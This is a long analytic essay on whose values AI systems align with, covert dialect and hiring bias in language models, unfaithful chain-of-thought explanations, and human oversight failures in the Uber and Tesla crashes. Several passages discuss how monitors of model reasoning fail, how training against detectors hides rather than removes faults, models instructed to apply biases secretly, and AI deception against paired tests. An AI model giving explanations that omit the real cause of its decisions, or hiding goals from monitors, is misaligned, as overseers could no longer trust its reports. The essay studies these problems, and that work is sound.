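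*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) concludes from results like this that no single voting procedure can align AI with everyone, and that aligning a system with all individuals will always violate some user's private ethical preferences. This is a fair reading of the theorems, but a voting rule can be defensible without being perfect. Voters mostly accept the results of elections held under imperfect rules because the rules were public beforehand. Mishra likewise recommends requiring developers to disclose their voting rules.

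Arrow's theorem also assumes that the only information available is how people rank the options. Halpern and colleagues describe ways to learn more. One comparison per rater can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split into halves with strong opposing preferences, but two can under certain conditions. The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

With that information, developers could optimise for almost any goal, but they would still have to choose one. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to every user, while another is worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. A developer who adds up the benefits will find the answers equally good, while one who multiplies them will prefer the first, even though both have the same data.

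Another remedy, Nash learning from human feedback, compares answers in pairs instead of giving each one a score. It trains the model to produce a mixture of answers that raters would prefer at least half the time to those of any rival model. If most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the model varies its answers. Halpern and colleagues report that in one standard model of how raters choose, this achieves the best possible guarantee against a large loss of welfare. But some people might reasonably object to an assistant that gives different answers to the same moral question.

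### Choices that developers make without saying so

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that designers keep mistaking one kind of problem for another. The two kinds are *normative uncertainty*, where there is a right standard that the system could learn but has not yet learned, and *normative indeterminacy*, where people have not agreed on a standard, so there is nothing to learn. A hard choice, a term they take from the philosopher Ruth Chang, is one between options that matter about equally but have no common scale. Public safety and a defendant's liberty are a plausible example.

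They argue that research on value alignment, including work on existential risk, mostly treats hard choices as uncertainty and assumes that people have a structure of preferences that a machine could discover by watching them. They cite Soares as an example. The criticism came partly from inside the alignment field, since Gilbert then worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley.

Dobbe and colleagues hold that every design ranks some people's values above others', whether or not the developers discuss it. In the COMPAS dispute, for example, Northpointe defended its tool with the measure that matters most to a judge, and a defendant looking at his score could not have known that another measure existed. Similarly, a developer building a reward model can choose between the Borda and Copeland voting rules without knowing either by name.

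They propose that developers state publicly whom a system is for and how to judge it, and give the people it affects ways to object throughout its life. They treat dissent as useful feedback because it can show that the original specification was wrong. They do not explain who should decide when objectors and developers still disagree. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, makes a similar point about Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling's 2025 proposal to align AI with principles chosen through a fair process. He finds this more plausible than searching for one correct set of values, but says the problem then becomes how to define a fair process.

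Some researchers would avoid the conflict by building different systems for different groups, as Mishra suggests. That could work for a chatbot's tone or religious advice, but not when the answer one person gets affects somebody else, because a judge and a defendant can't each have their own risk score.

### Yudkowsky's two answers

In his 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky asked whose values a superintelligent AI should follow. He proposed that it work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up closer together. The AI would then act where those extrapolated wishes agreed, rather than obey its programmers' values or give people what they currently say they want. Part of his aim was to give people no reason to fight over whose values went into the machine.

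This proposal handles the Pell Grant case well. Well-off students who understood what the information meant to others would probably put up with a minor annoyance, so their extrapolated wishes would match those of poorer students. It is less clear that judges and defendants would agree on how many wrongful flags are worth one prevented crime. Dobbe and colleagues' criticism therefore applies only partly. Yudkowsky did not assume that people agree, or that they always would after reflection, but his proposal gives the AI little guidance where they would still disagree. Nobody knows how to carry out the extrapolation, and people could disagree about that too.

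His other answer is to put the question off. In point 24 of the lethalities list, he calls coherent extrapolated volition far out of reach for a first attempt at AGI. His *minimality principle*, quoted at length in the post *Yudkowsky on AGI ethics*, is that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that prevents later AGIs from destroying the world. By "least dangerous" he means requiring the least dangerous thinking from the AI, even if the plan's physical steps look more drastic. For example, he considers it dangerous for an AI to search for strategies in every possible field, so a well-designed AI would do this rarely and where programmers could see it.

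Such a design would also avoid moral reasoning. The post gives the example of an AI that makes two strawberries identical down to their cells, without doing anything disruptive. People who disagree about abortion can still agree that the AI should not kill anyone to make a strawberry. The post's author, rather than Yudkowsky, adds that developers who need a full theory of value aggregation to make such a system safe have made a catastrophic design mistake and should start again.

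This argument has support outside the pessimists' circle. Smart and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Collin Burns and others that also assumes developers can align a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe without first solving value aggregation. Smart and colleagues object that if researchers keep leaving that problem to others, today's narrow methods may become permanent.

### Does the narrow-task answer cover general assistants?

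The minimality principle is sound on its own terms as advice about what to build first, but it does not describe what companies have built. About a billion people now use general assistants, and they ask about abortion, benefits and how to raise their children. An assistant has to answer or decline, and declining also favours some users over others. Its developers settled many of these questions when they chose raters and combined their ratings.

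A pessimist can reply that this is why nobody should build powerful general systems with current methods. That reply is consistent, but then today's developers can't use the principle to decide how to handle disagreement among their users.

The plan in the principle also involves a value conflict. A group that used an AGI to prevent all later ones from destroying the world would be deciding for everyone what other people may build. Even if the AGI needed no theory of value aggregation, its operators would need a reason for the rest of the world to accept their decision. MIRI's call to halt AI development until alignment is solved, which Großmann quotes, needs broad agreement too. Both proposals leave the hard choice to people, which may well be safer than leaving it to an AI.

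Most of the conflicts in this research concern justice rather than survival. A court that chooses equal positive predictive value over equal error rates may treat people unfairly, but its choice doesn't raise the risk of extinction, and Yudkowsky excludes such questions from alignment in his point −2. However, an experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how a hidden conflict can also weaken a safeguard.

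The researchers trained reward models on a public set of ratings in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness ratings scored the harmful answer higher for 4% of the prompts, but it was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers. A model trained on both sets of ratings scored the harmful answer higher for 25%.

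The researchers also trained models that estimated a range of scores for each answer, and judged answers by the bottom of the range. The best of these models preferred the harmful answer for 13% of the prompts, and was almost as good at recognising helpfulness as the ordinary model. This cautious rule is also a choice between values, since it gives more weight to whichever raters object most, but the researchers made that choice deliberately and could measure what was lost. The result concerns people misusing a chatbot rather than an AI with its own goals, so it supports only part of the pessimists' case.

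### A different problem from misalignment

COMPAS's unequal error rates do not arise in the same way as the specification failures that the pessimists fear. The judge and the defendant want different things, and a tool could serve either of them perfectly. The Pell Grant example does involve a specification failure, if the company wanted its chatbot to help all students and used a measure that ignored how much the students cared. Better questions for raters could fix much of that part of the problem.

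Better forecasts reduce the conflict over error rates, and a model that predicts each rater's views precisely would make the count more accurate, but neither settles how to weigh one person against another. A very capable system could also make disagreement disappear by persuading people. Großmann warns that AI may shift the values people use to judge it, and if it does, agreement among users would no longer be good evidence that the system treats them fairly.

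The pessimists had recognized the general problem. Yudkowsky wrote about whose values should guide an AI 12 years before the COMPAS dispute, and he later gave a reason for postponing the question. But he did not explain in either answer what happens when developers postpone it and train on people's ratings anyway. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that when part of the context is hidden, such training applies a voting rule by default, and they knew of no earlier analysis of that case.

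## Bias that training hides without removing

People who rate a chatbot's answers can mark down a racist remark. But they can't tell whether a user with a different name or dialect would have got a better answer, because they see only the answers they are rating. Training on their ratings may therefore remove prejudice that is visible in a single answer but leave prejudice that shows only when somebody compares answers given to different users.

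### Pairs that differ in one cue

Economists devised a test for this kind of bias in employers long before anyone used it on an AI. They send out fictitious job applications with equal qualifications and change only the name. A single rejection doesn't prove bias, but a difference in rejection rates across thousands of applications shows that employers respond to the name.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the test on 14 language models, using real job postings and 24,024 pairs of invented candidates. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, advanced only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. An earlier field experiment found a gap of 1.6 points at 108 of America's largest companies.

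### Dialect prejudice

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, later published in *Nature*, changed the dialect instead of the name. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English, so "I be so happy when I wake up" became "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each version into a prompt such as "A person who says this tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with "intelligent", "lazy" or another adjective. They also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects, which is more realistic but lets the subject matter vary too, and pooled the results of both comparisons.

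Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4. The adjectives the models linked most strongly to African American English included "dirty", "lazy" and "rude". Together, these adjectives were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded since 1933. When the prompt named African Americans openly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant" and "passionate". The researchers call the prejudice against the dialect covert and the attitude to the named group overt.

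The dialect also affected the models' decisions. They matched speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard rather than professor or economist. In imaginary trials where the defendant's own words were the only evidence, they convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1% of the time. When the defendant was guilty of first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English. No court decides cases this way, so these results show that the association can change a verdict but don't measure how often it would.

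Hofmann and colleagues examined the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the overt adjectives rose from −0.2 for GPT-3 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5, while that of the covert adjectives did not change significantly (−1.1 to −1.0). Larger models understood the dialect better and showed less overt prejudice but more covert prejudice.

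Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches models to hide their racism. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that raters penalised open insults and the training left the rest of the racism unchanged. The ratings may even have made that remaining racism worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models often gave lower scores to text in African American English.

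### Dialect in newer models

The models in that study are now old. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) asked ten models with downloadable weights about possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. All ten linked African American English to more negative words when judging roommates, and nine did so for neighbours.

The effects were small, however, and only modestly larger than the differences that appeared when the researchers replaced the dialects with trivial preferences, such as liking red or blue. African American English also made some opposite descriptions more likely at the same time, such as "dirty" and "clean" for a roommate, though "dirty" rose more. The models also predicted African American English less well than the other three varieties, so part of the result may reflect confusion rather than prejudice.

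In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate paired tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap in ratings between dialects grew when a model was shown both tweets at once, as it might be when ranking job candidates, and grew further when the prompt named the dialects. This seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues, whose models gave more favorable responses when the prompt mentioned race. But Hofmann's prompts named a group of people, while Kondapally's named a way of writing. Training could easily have improved what models say about African Americans but not what they say about the dialect.

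Kondapally and colleagues also trained a model to give both tweets in a pair the same score. The gap shrank for several traits when the model rated tweets separately, but the improvement was inconsistent when it compared them directly.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found a possible reason why such training misses its target. The study compared Meta's Llama 3 70B before and after the training meant to make it safe and helpful. When the researchers asked outright whether "black" went with things like guilt and weapons, the model's agreement fell from 49.6% before training to 8.1% afterward. But when they asked it to match "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet", the share of stereotyped matches rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. Random matching would give 50%.

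Sun and colleagues found that the training had made a smaller version of the model treat the two words as colours rather than races. They suggest that this is why the safeguards against racism were not triggered. Inserting the model's own representation of race cut stereotyped matches from 97.3% to 71.2%, which supports this explanation. Still, some of the matches may reflect colour rather than race, since many revolvers are black. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words, the larger model's rate of stereotyped matches was 38.5%.

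### Hiring with realistic detail

In hiring tests, the old bias in favour of White names has largely disappeared. Every model from 2024 or later in Gao and colleagues' audit either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. Most also favoured women. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or gender.

The result depends on which decision the model is asked to make, though. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions. Estimates for the male versions averaged 1% to 3% higher. Much of the difference came from descriptions the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. But in some tests a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate even when the descriptions were identical,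 a bias that an audit of interview decisions alone would miss.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that a model can do well on a simple bias test and still discriminate in a more realistic one. Instructions not to discriminate initially brought the gaps in interview rates close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some runs they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these changes, the gaps reached as much as 12 percentage points. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap, for example, rose from 2 points to 11.

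Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description of its culture were causing the gaps, but removing the phrases made little difference.

Models seem to have absorbed their prejudice against a dialect from the web and kept it through later training. But later training may well have created the preference for Black candidates, since it runs against the usual pattern of discrimination. Gao and colleagues suggest this explanation for the reversal after 2023, although they tested only one model from that year. The prompts told the models not to discriminate, so an employer who relied on those instructions would not have got what they asked for, even if some people might welcome the preference as a correction.

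### Reasons that omit the cause

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text, called a chain of thought, can omit what drove the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 with a benchmark of questions about social bias. An employer who reads a model's reasoning to check for bias might therefore miss it. Some safety researchers want to monitor the same text for signs of misbehaviour.

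Karvonen and Marks found the same omission in hiring. They searched the explanations of three commercial models in settings where the decisions were significantly biased and found no mention of race or gender. They also found no mention of either in the reasoning of Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length, on 63 CVs for which changing the candidate's race or gender had changed its decision.

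These searches covered only race and gender. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for other factors. One language model proposes factors that might affect a decision, and the system adds each one to hundreds of applications or removes it from them. The system reports a factor if it changes decisions and the tested model cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

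Across seven models, unstated preferences shifted hiring decisions by about 3 to 5 percentage points, mostly in favour of women and Black candidates. The method also found factors that nobody had specified in advance, such as a formal writing style in loan applications. In one loan case, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model cited the same debt-to-income ratio both times, but it said in one explanation that the ratio was too high and in the other that the applicant's good credit outweighed it.

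Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, Grok's responses mentioned such details and described them as irrelevant. Such a statement is no more trustworthy than leaving the details out until someone compares the decisions.

The problem also appears outside sensitive subjects. According to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, models sometimes answer yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and give a coherent argument each time. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more reliable on problems a model cannot solve without it. This doesn't apply to screening CVs, because it is easy to find a respectable reason for either decision.

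### Changing the model's internals

Karvonen and Marks had more success when they edited the models directly. As a language model reads a text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for prompts about Black people and for prompts about White people, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction that tracks race. They then moved every activation to the midpoint along that direction:

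v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction (scaled to length 1), and b is the midpoint. If the White average along u is 2 and the Black average is 6, the edit sets every activation's component along u to 4 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was a college, such as the historically Black Morehouse College. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, depending on the model. The method needs access to a model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks could use it only on the four open models they tested. Anyone using it also has to decide beforehand which trait to neutralise.

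A model can make fair decisions and still represent groups differently internally. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 12B matched mortgage applications with Black and White names. The model treated the two groups alike, but the difference between its activations for them grew from layer to layer. By adding this difference back at certain middle layers, the researchers could reverse nearly all the decisions in one direction, though far fewer in the other.

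The researchers added the signal at 5 to 40 times its average size, so the experiment shows that it can affect a decision, not that it does in normal use. Two of their other results are more concerning in practice. They used another language model to find prompts that made Gemma discriminate against Black applicants, even though the prompts didn't ask it to. Adjusting fewer than 6,000 numbers in a single layer also made Gemma discriminate consistently.

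### Hidden properties in the lethalities list

In point 17 of the lethalities list, Yudkowsky argues that developers have no general way to give a system a particular inner property, or to verify that it has it, because training acts on outward behaviour. The mortgage study is a small example of how hard verification is. Tripathy and Buckmann also tried to trace the racial difference to specific, interpretable features inside the model, but could not.

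The hiring edit is a partial counterexample. Karvonen and Marks found a property inside the model, changed it, and confirmed that the model's decisions changed as intended. But they knew what to look for, and they had matched examples for finding it and checking the result. It is much harder to produce matched examples of an AI that intends harm and one that doesn't.

According to point 27, training a system against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some bad ones that are harder to detect. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) had shown something close to this four years earlier in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained text classifiers to keep a detector from identifying an author's demographic traits from the classifiers' internal representations. By the end of training, the detector did no better than chance, but a new detector trained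 on the same representations recovered much of the information.

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) reached a similar conclusion about word embeddings, which represent single words. Two popular methods of removing gender bias greatly reduced it on the measure they targeted, but the distances between supposedly neutral words still revealed the bias. Both studies fit point 27 better than the work on human feedback does, because raters judge a model's output rather than its internal representations.

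### A learned association or a concealed goal

In point 31, Yudkowsky argues that an AI with enough strategic awareness can choose its outputs to deceive people, so they can't learn from its behaviour anything it might want to hide. None of the bias studies shows a system doing this of its own accord. A name or dialect can shift a model's decision through associations learned in training, and the model can then write a plausible explanation about qualifications. Deception would also require the model to have a goal and a reason to leave that goal out of the explanation.

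Two results favour the simpler account. Sun and colleagues found more stereotyping where the model had failed to represent race at all, which is hard to describe as hiding something. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, asking for written reasoning removed the racial gap in one setting, but the gap returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. A system with a goal of favouring certain candidates would probably continue to favour them when asked for its reasoning.

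The omission alone doesn't show whether a model is hiding a bias deliberately, because models can also leave out a cause when instructed to. Arcuschin and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to apply various biases in secret, and their method caught 34 of 40. They argue that the gap between reasons and causes weakens monitoring whether or not it is deliberate. That is true of monitoring that relies on the written reasons, but intent does matter for paired tests, which work because the model isn't trying to pass them. A model that was deliberately hiding a preference could recognise an invented pair and treat both candidates alike. The fairness researchers' best tool therefore relies on models not behaving as described in point 31.

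In these cases, as with the alignment failures that pessimists fear, it is hard to verify that training has fixed the problem. Developers train away the faults they can see and can easily mistake this for removing the cause. But the studies are not evidence of an inner alignment failure in which a system pursues a goal of its own.

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are less biased. Larger models showed more bias in Hofmann and colleagues' tests, but newer ones do better in simple hiring audits. However, Gao and colleagues' audit gave models only basic details of each job, much like the simple tests that models passed until Karvonen and Marks added context. Training for step-by-step reasoning hasn't clearly helped either. In a loan test, Arcuschin and colleagues found as many unstated biases in the reasoning model QwQ-32B as in a similar model without that training. If written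 reasoning is reliable mainly on problems that require it, it may become less informative as models learn to solve more problems without it.

The pessimists had stated the general difficulty by 2022. But bias researchers had already published experimental evidence for something like point 27, and the point mentions none of it. Alignment researchers outside the pessimists' circle have since taken up the subject, including Marks, who works at Anthropic, and Arcuschin's team, which had support from an alignment research programme. Karvonen and Marks say the subject is of interest because developers have made race and gender bias a priority, and if their remedies for it fail this easily, faults that have had less attention have probably survived too.

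## Human supervisors who do not catch the error

Paired tests can expose a hidden bias, but many organisations rely instead on a person who watches an AI system at work, or approves its decisions, and steps in when something goes wrong. That safeguard fails if the person isn't paying attention, or if they are but still can't recognise the mistake. The best-documented accidents involve inattention, while Yudkowsky's list is mostly about errors that no human supervisor could recognise.

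### Matching real accidents to a list of problems

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) asked whether the vocabulary of AI safety fits accidents that have already happened. Their short workshop paper, whose newest references date from 2020, returns to the five problems that Amodei and colleagues listed in 2016. Amodei's group defined an accident as a case in which designers had a task in mind and the system they built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results", and they sorted accidents by where in the technical process things went wrong. Raji and Dobbe found real cases that fit three of the five problems and looked for causes that the original descriptions left out.

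Raji and Dobbe's example of harmful side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. The contest exposed subscribers' private records, and Netflix cancelled it after a lawsuit. The 2016 list treats side effects as harms that designers fail to foresee. Raji and Dobbe argue that developers sometimes know about the harm and accept it because it falls on people with less power.

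They classified two fatal car crashes as problems of safe exploration, which means letting a system learn by trial and error without doing serious damage. A cleaning robot, for example, should experiment with mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Uber and Tesla were collecting training data on public roads, so pedestrians and other drivers shared the risk.

Raji and Dobbe conclude that the list covers some of what goes wrong but leaves out everyday engineering practice and the people outside the design team. They picked their cases to fit the categories, so the paper can't show how common these causes are. The crashes are still a good test of the argument, because accident investigators published detailed findings on both.

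### The Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". Each time the classification changed, it treated her as a new object and ignored where she had been, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

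The software recognised an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms and partly to let the operator take over. By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid hitting her, and the engineers had designed it not to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe.

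The operator was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact, looked up with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

Uber had also removed or neglected other safeguards. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. With that system on, the car avoided the crash in 17 of Volvo's 20 simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

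Raji and Dobbe use that last detail well. The crash looks like a case of "absent supervision", a problem safety researchers had already named, but Uber's managers had a way to supervise the operators and seldom used it. The paper is less accurate about the official finding. It gives Uber's inadequate safety culture as the cause, but the NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and traced several contributing factors to the safety culture.

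Raji and Dobbe also write that investigators rarely attribute such cases to a technical malfunction. That is true here in the narrow sense that the software worked as designed. But the NTSB criticised the design, and Uber later changed how the car tracked pedestrians and when it braked. Either better software or a more attentive operator could have prevented the death.

### The Tesla crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit the side of a truck that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. He was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs the driver to watch the road. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) calculated that he and the truck driver had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other and respond. The Tesla driver neither braked nor steered. His last recorded action was to set the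 cruising speed to 74 miles per hour, almost two minutes before the crash. The car's emergency braking did not activate, because Tesla had not designed it for traffic crossing the road.

Autopilot used detection of the driver's hands on the steering wheel as its measure of whether he was paying attention. It was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected his hands for 25 seconds, about 1% of the time. It displayed seven warnings, six of which progressed to a chime. At one point it went nearly six minutes without detecting his hands.

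The NTSB called this measure a poor substitute for attention, because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. Even so, the measure indicated a problem on this trip. Tesla instructed drivers in its manual to keep their hands on the wheel at all times and to use automatic steering only on roads with entry and exit ramps, but the software let this driver ignore both instructions. After the crash, Tesla shortened the time before a warning and made automatic steering unavailable for an hour after three ignored alerts.

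Raji and Dobbe describe a "bewildered and terrified driver" who was not prepared to act, but the NTSB found no sign that he knew the truck was there. A driver who freezes might need practice at taking over, but one who hasn't seen the truck needs a reason to keep looking at the road. The NTSB blamed both the truck driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's overreliance on Autopilot, and said Tesla's design had contributed to that overreliance.

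### Watson and the cancer doctors

The third case concerns scalable oversight, the list's name for the problem of having too little time to check a system's work, which let the cleaning robot throw away phones. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson meant to advise doctors on cancer treatment. Privacy laws prevented the use of patients' records, so the system drew on official guidelines and journal articles.

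According to Raji and Dobbe, Watson often gave advice that was too general to help and adapted poorly to new evidence. In 2018 American regulators approved a drug for tumours with a particular mutation after results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Specialists revised the lung cancer guidelines to recommend testing for the mutation, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions.

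Raji and Dobbe write that the programme closed as a result, without any doctor having the confidence to use it on actual patients. The drug can't have been the reason, since they date its approval to 2018 and cite a 2017 article for the closure. The doctors knew enough about cancer to judge Watson's advice, and they could decline it before it affected anyone. Watson is therefore better evidence that published guidelines were a bad proxy for experience with patients than that supervisors missed an error.

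### Why people stop watching

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine hasn't flagged it. Automation complacency, a closely related term, means poor monitoring of an automated system. The NTSB considers the Uber operator's long distraction a typical effect of complacency, and cites earlier examples from air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship.

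People are bad at waiting passively for rare events, and they detect failures less often when a system seldom fails. Complacency tends to be lower in simple tasks. People also misjudge what a system can do, especially if its name or marketing suggests that it can manage alone. The Uber operator spent nearly a third of her trip looking down towards her phone. Earlier in the trip, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened.

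Suppose a system makes 100 dangerous errors in 1,000 hours and its supervisor catches 90 of them. Engineers improve it until it makes only one such error every 1,000 hours, but the supervisor gets used to it working well and now catches only half of its errors. The improved system is still much safer, since an error gets past the supervisor once every 2,000 hours instead of once every 100. But a company that still assumed its supervisor caught 90% of errors would expect to miss one every 10,000 hours, when it would actually miss five.

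Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects to the word "complacency" because it blames the operator's state of mind. The test car had completed the route 72 times without trouble, which he argues made a loss of vigilance inevitable. He finds it inexplicable that the NTSB went on to name the operator as the probable cause. He is right that a company's safety plan shouldn't rely on a level of attention that people can't sustain. But the operator was streaming a video against company policy, which is more than a loss of vigilance. Supervisors could have caught that too by checking the recordings.

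Uber's changes after the crash suggest it accepted much of this criticism. It put a second operator back in the car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The company also kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, so the car had a safeguard that didn't depend on anyone's attention.

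### Laws that require a human in the loop

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 such policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. He argues that the evidence suggests people can't, so the policies give a false sense of security. An agency can justify adopting a faulty or controversial algorithm by citing the human reviewer as a safeguard, and can then more easily avoid responsibility for the harm.

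Arizona's rules for self-driving cars fit this argument closely, although Green writes about algorithms that governments use. On 1 March 2018, 17 days before Herzberg's death, the governor ordered companies that tested cars with nobody inside to declare in writing that the cars met federal safety standards and could reach a reasonably safe state if the automation failed. Companies that kept a person in the car did not have to make that declaration, so Uber didn't submit one, and its car received less scrutiny because it had an operator.

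Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their plan for human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the case before the agency could go ahead. This shifts responsibility from individual reviewers to institutions, but institutions can also fail to check. Arizona's transport department, for example, had no process for verifying the declarations it did receive.

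Green's argument also doesn't show that human review is useless, as the doctors in Houston demonstrate. How well review works depends a good deal on the reviewers' working conditions. *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (Ford School, 2025) quotes him on the people who review banned Gmail accounts, who have many cases and "a tight schedule". Reviewers with more time and fewer cases might do better, but an agency that bought the software to save labour has little reason to arrange this.

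*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government, from the White House's national policy framework to new state legislation.

### Plans that nobody can check

In points 28 to 30 of the lethalities list, Yudkowsky argues that even a fully attentive supervisor can't help. In point 28, he argues that people can't mentally check all the possibilities that a more intelligent system examines, or foresee everything its outputs will do. He adds in point 29 that those outputs pass through a huge and partly unknown world before they have their real consequences, so people can't tell by inspecting them whether the result will be good. In point 30, he applies this to any plan powerful enough to save the world from other AIs. Such a plan would be valuable because it relied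 on things people didn't know, which is also why they couldn't check it.

Similarly, a beginner watching a chess grandmaster can't tell which strange-looking moves are mistakes, however closely they pay attention.

Commenters on the list disputed this. One argued that checking is easier than producing, as with mathematical proofs, and that developers could make human raters more reliable by dividing tasks into parts and having AI models write critiques. Someone replied that a powerful search can defeat a flawed check. If a reviewer would wrongly approve one bad plan in 1,000, about ten out of 10,000 would pass, and a system that searches for whatever the reviewer approves will tend to find those ten. Another commenter said the checking steps then become the real specification, whatever people had in mind. This is the bad proxy problem again, with the reviewer's approval as the proxy.

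The disagreement depends on how many important tasks can be reliably checked. A computer can verify every step of a formal proof, however clever its author. No comparable procedure can verify a plan to cure cancer or reorganise an economy, because the plan's effects depend on facts that nobody has written down. Checking such a plan part by part helps only if the danger is visible in one of the parts. Points 28 to 30 are therefore strongest for ambitious actions in the world and weakest for work that people can test before relying on it.

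### What attentive supervision would change

Failing to watch a system is a different problem from failing to understand it. In Tempe, anyone who looked up could have seen a woman crossing the road, even if they knew nothing about Uber's software. The crashes share only one part of the feared failure's mechanism. In both, an organisation relies on a human check that protects it less than it believes.

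As systems become more capable, the first problem can lead to the second. A manager who has checked and approved hundreds of good plans may get into the habit of approving them and keep doing so once the plans are too complicated for her to judge. Her signature would look the same before and after that change. An attentive reviewer with the authority to reject a plan because she doesn't understand it could at least notice when the plans had become too complicated, though she still couldn't tell whether they were safe.

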